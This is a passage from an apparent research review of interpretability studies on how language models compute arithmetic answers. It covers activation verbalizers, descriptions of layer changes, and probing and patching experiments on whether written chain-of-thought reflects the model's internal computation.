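Even a sensible description is hard to interpret. For a problem about the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description gave the correct formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer, 20. Gemma might have used the formula to calculate the answer, or it might have remembered both. The description didn't include the intermediate values, 5 (8 − 3) and 40 (8 × 5). If researchers could find the 5 in Gemma's activations, they could test whether Gemma uses the formula by replacing the 5 with 6. Gemma should then answer 24 if it does.

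Wrong answers were potentially more revealing, because a description might explain a mistake whose cause is hard to guess. Of the descriptions for Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only 2 explained the mistake reasonably clearly. In one of these two cases, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them.

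The researchers edited this description to match the actual question, and steering with the result corrected Gemma's answer. But a control on 65 selected problems undermines this success. Steering with a problem's own edited description corrected 11 answers, while steering with one from a random other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct Gemma's answer.

The mention of Carmichael numbers could also have been a guess. Gemma mentioned them in 3 of 10 attempts when given the problem and the answer 561 and asked to invent a description. More generally, reconstructions from the real descriptions were no better than could reasonably be expected from invented ones. The verbalizer may therefore have worked out the problem and the answer from the activation, then filled in a plausible method.

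### Describing what layers change

An activation shows the state of a calculation at one point, so a description of the change between two points might say more about the method. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on this change:

change = residual stream after the last layer in the stack − residual stream before the first

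The first experiment covered all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The descriptions were supposed to identify which next tokens the layers made more or less likely and what kind of text would follow. They explained 50.3% of the variance in the changes.

Hao then checked 100 descriptions. In 20, the predicted continuation was plausible and the claims about tokens were correct. In 28, only the continuation was plausible, in another 28 only the claims about tokens were correct, and in 24 neither was. The descriptions often identified a broad category, such as a date or a number, but got the exact continuation wrong.

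Larger models may improve this, but describing the change across the whole model creates a more basic problem. That change is the sum of everything the layers add. A model that looked up 38 + 45 in a table and one that carried a 1 could start and finish in the same states, so even a perfect description of the change would not show which method the model used. Describing the change across fewer layers would help, because the two methods should differ in the states between the start and the finish.

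### When sub-answers appear in written reasoning

When a model writes out its working, researchers can compare each written result with the model's internal state at that moment. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model had to write the intermediate result B = 5 before answering A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every value, layer and token position, and tested the probes on equations outside their training data.

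Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written working, the best probe identified B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the working, the best accuracy rose to 100% for B and at least 97% for A. B usually became readable just before the model wrote it, and A became readable later. Across nine models, accuracy for A never exceeded 26% before the working began.

The researchers also added an equation that was irrelevant to the answer, such as C = 4 + 5. Probes identified C in at most 44% of cases. Qwen may therefore skip unnecessary calculations, although a linear probe could also miss a value that the model stores in another form.

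They then patched in activations from a problem with a different answer, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written working often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching the question had little effect. The 5 in "B = 5" also depended on the "2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the "2 + 3" in the question.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written working faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. The patches support this for the link between the working and the answer. But the researchers kept the written text fixed, so the model could still read the numbers there after they altered its internal representation of the question. They also left open how the model's state before the working affects what it writes.

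The results agree with Dalton's finding that Olmo's answers depend on the carries it has written. Kang and colleagues found a weaker link in GPT-OSS-20B, which often failed to use a number they had changed in its working. When a model works out an answer also depends on the task. Claude reached 21 and 42 without writing them down when it had to answer at once, and it had worked out 491 before the tool returned a result. The examples in Kudo and colleagues' prompts indicated that the model would have space to write each step, so it had little need to work out the answers earlier.

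Written working also doesn't show how the model carries out each step. "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" gives the intermediate value, but the model could have added 2 and 3 using a table, circles or heuristic neurons. The written value may also differ from the one the model had worked out. In several of Llama 3.2 3B's mistakes, a probe found the correct value of B earlier in the working, before the model wrote a wrong one.
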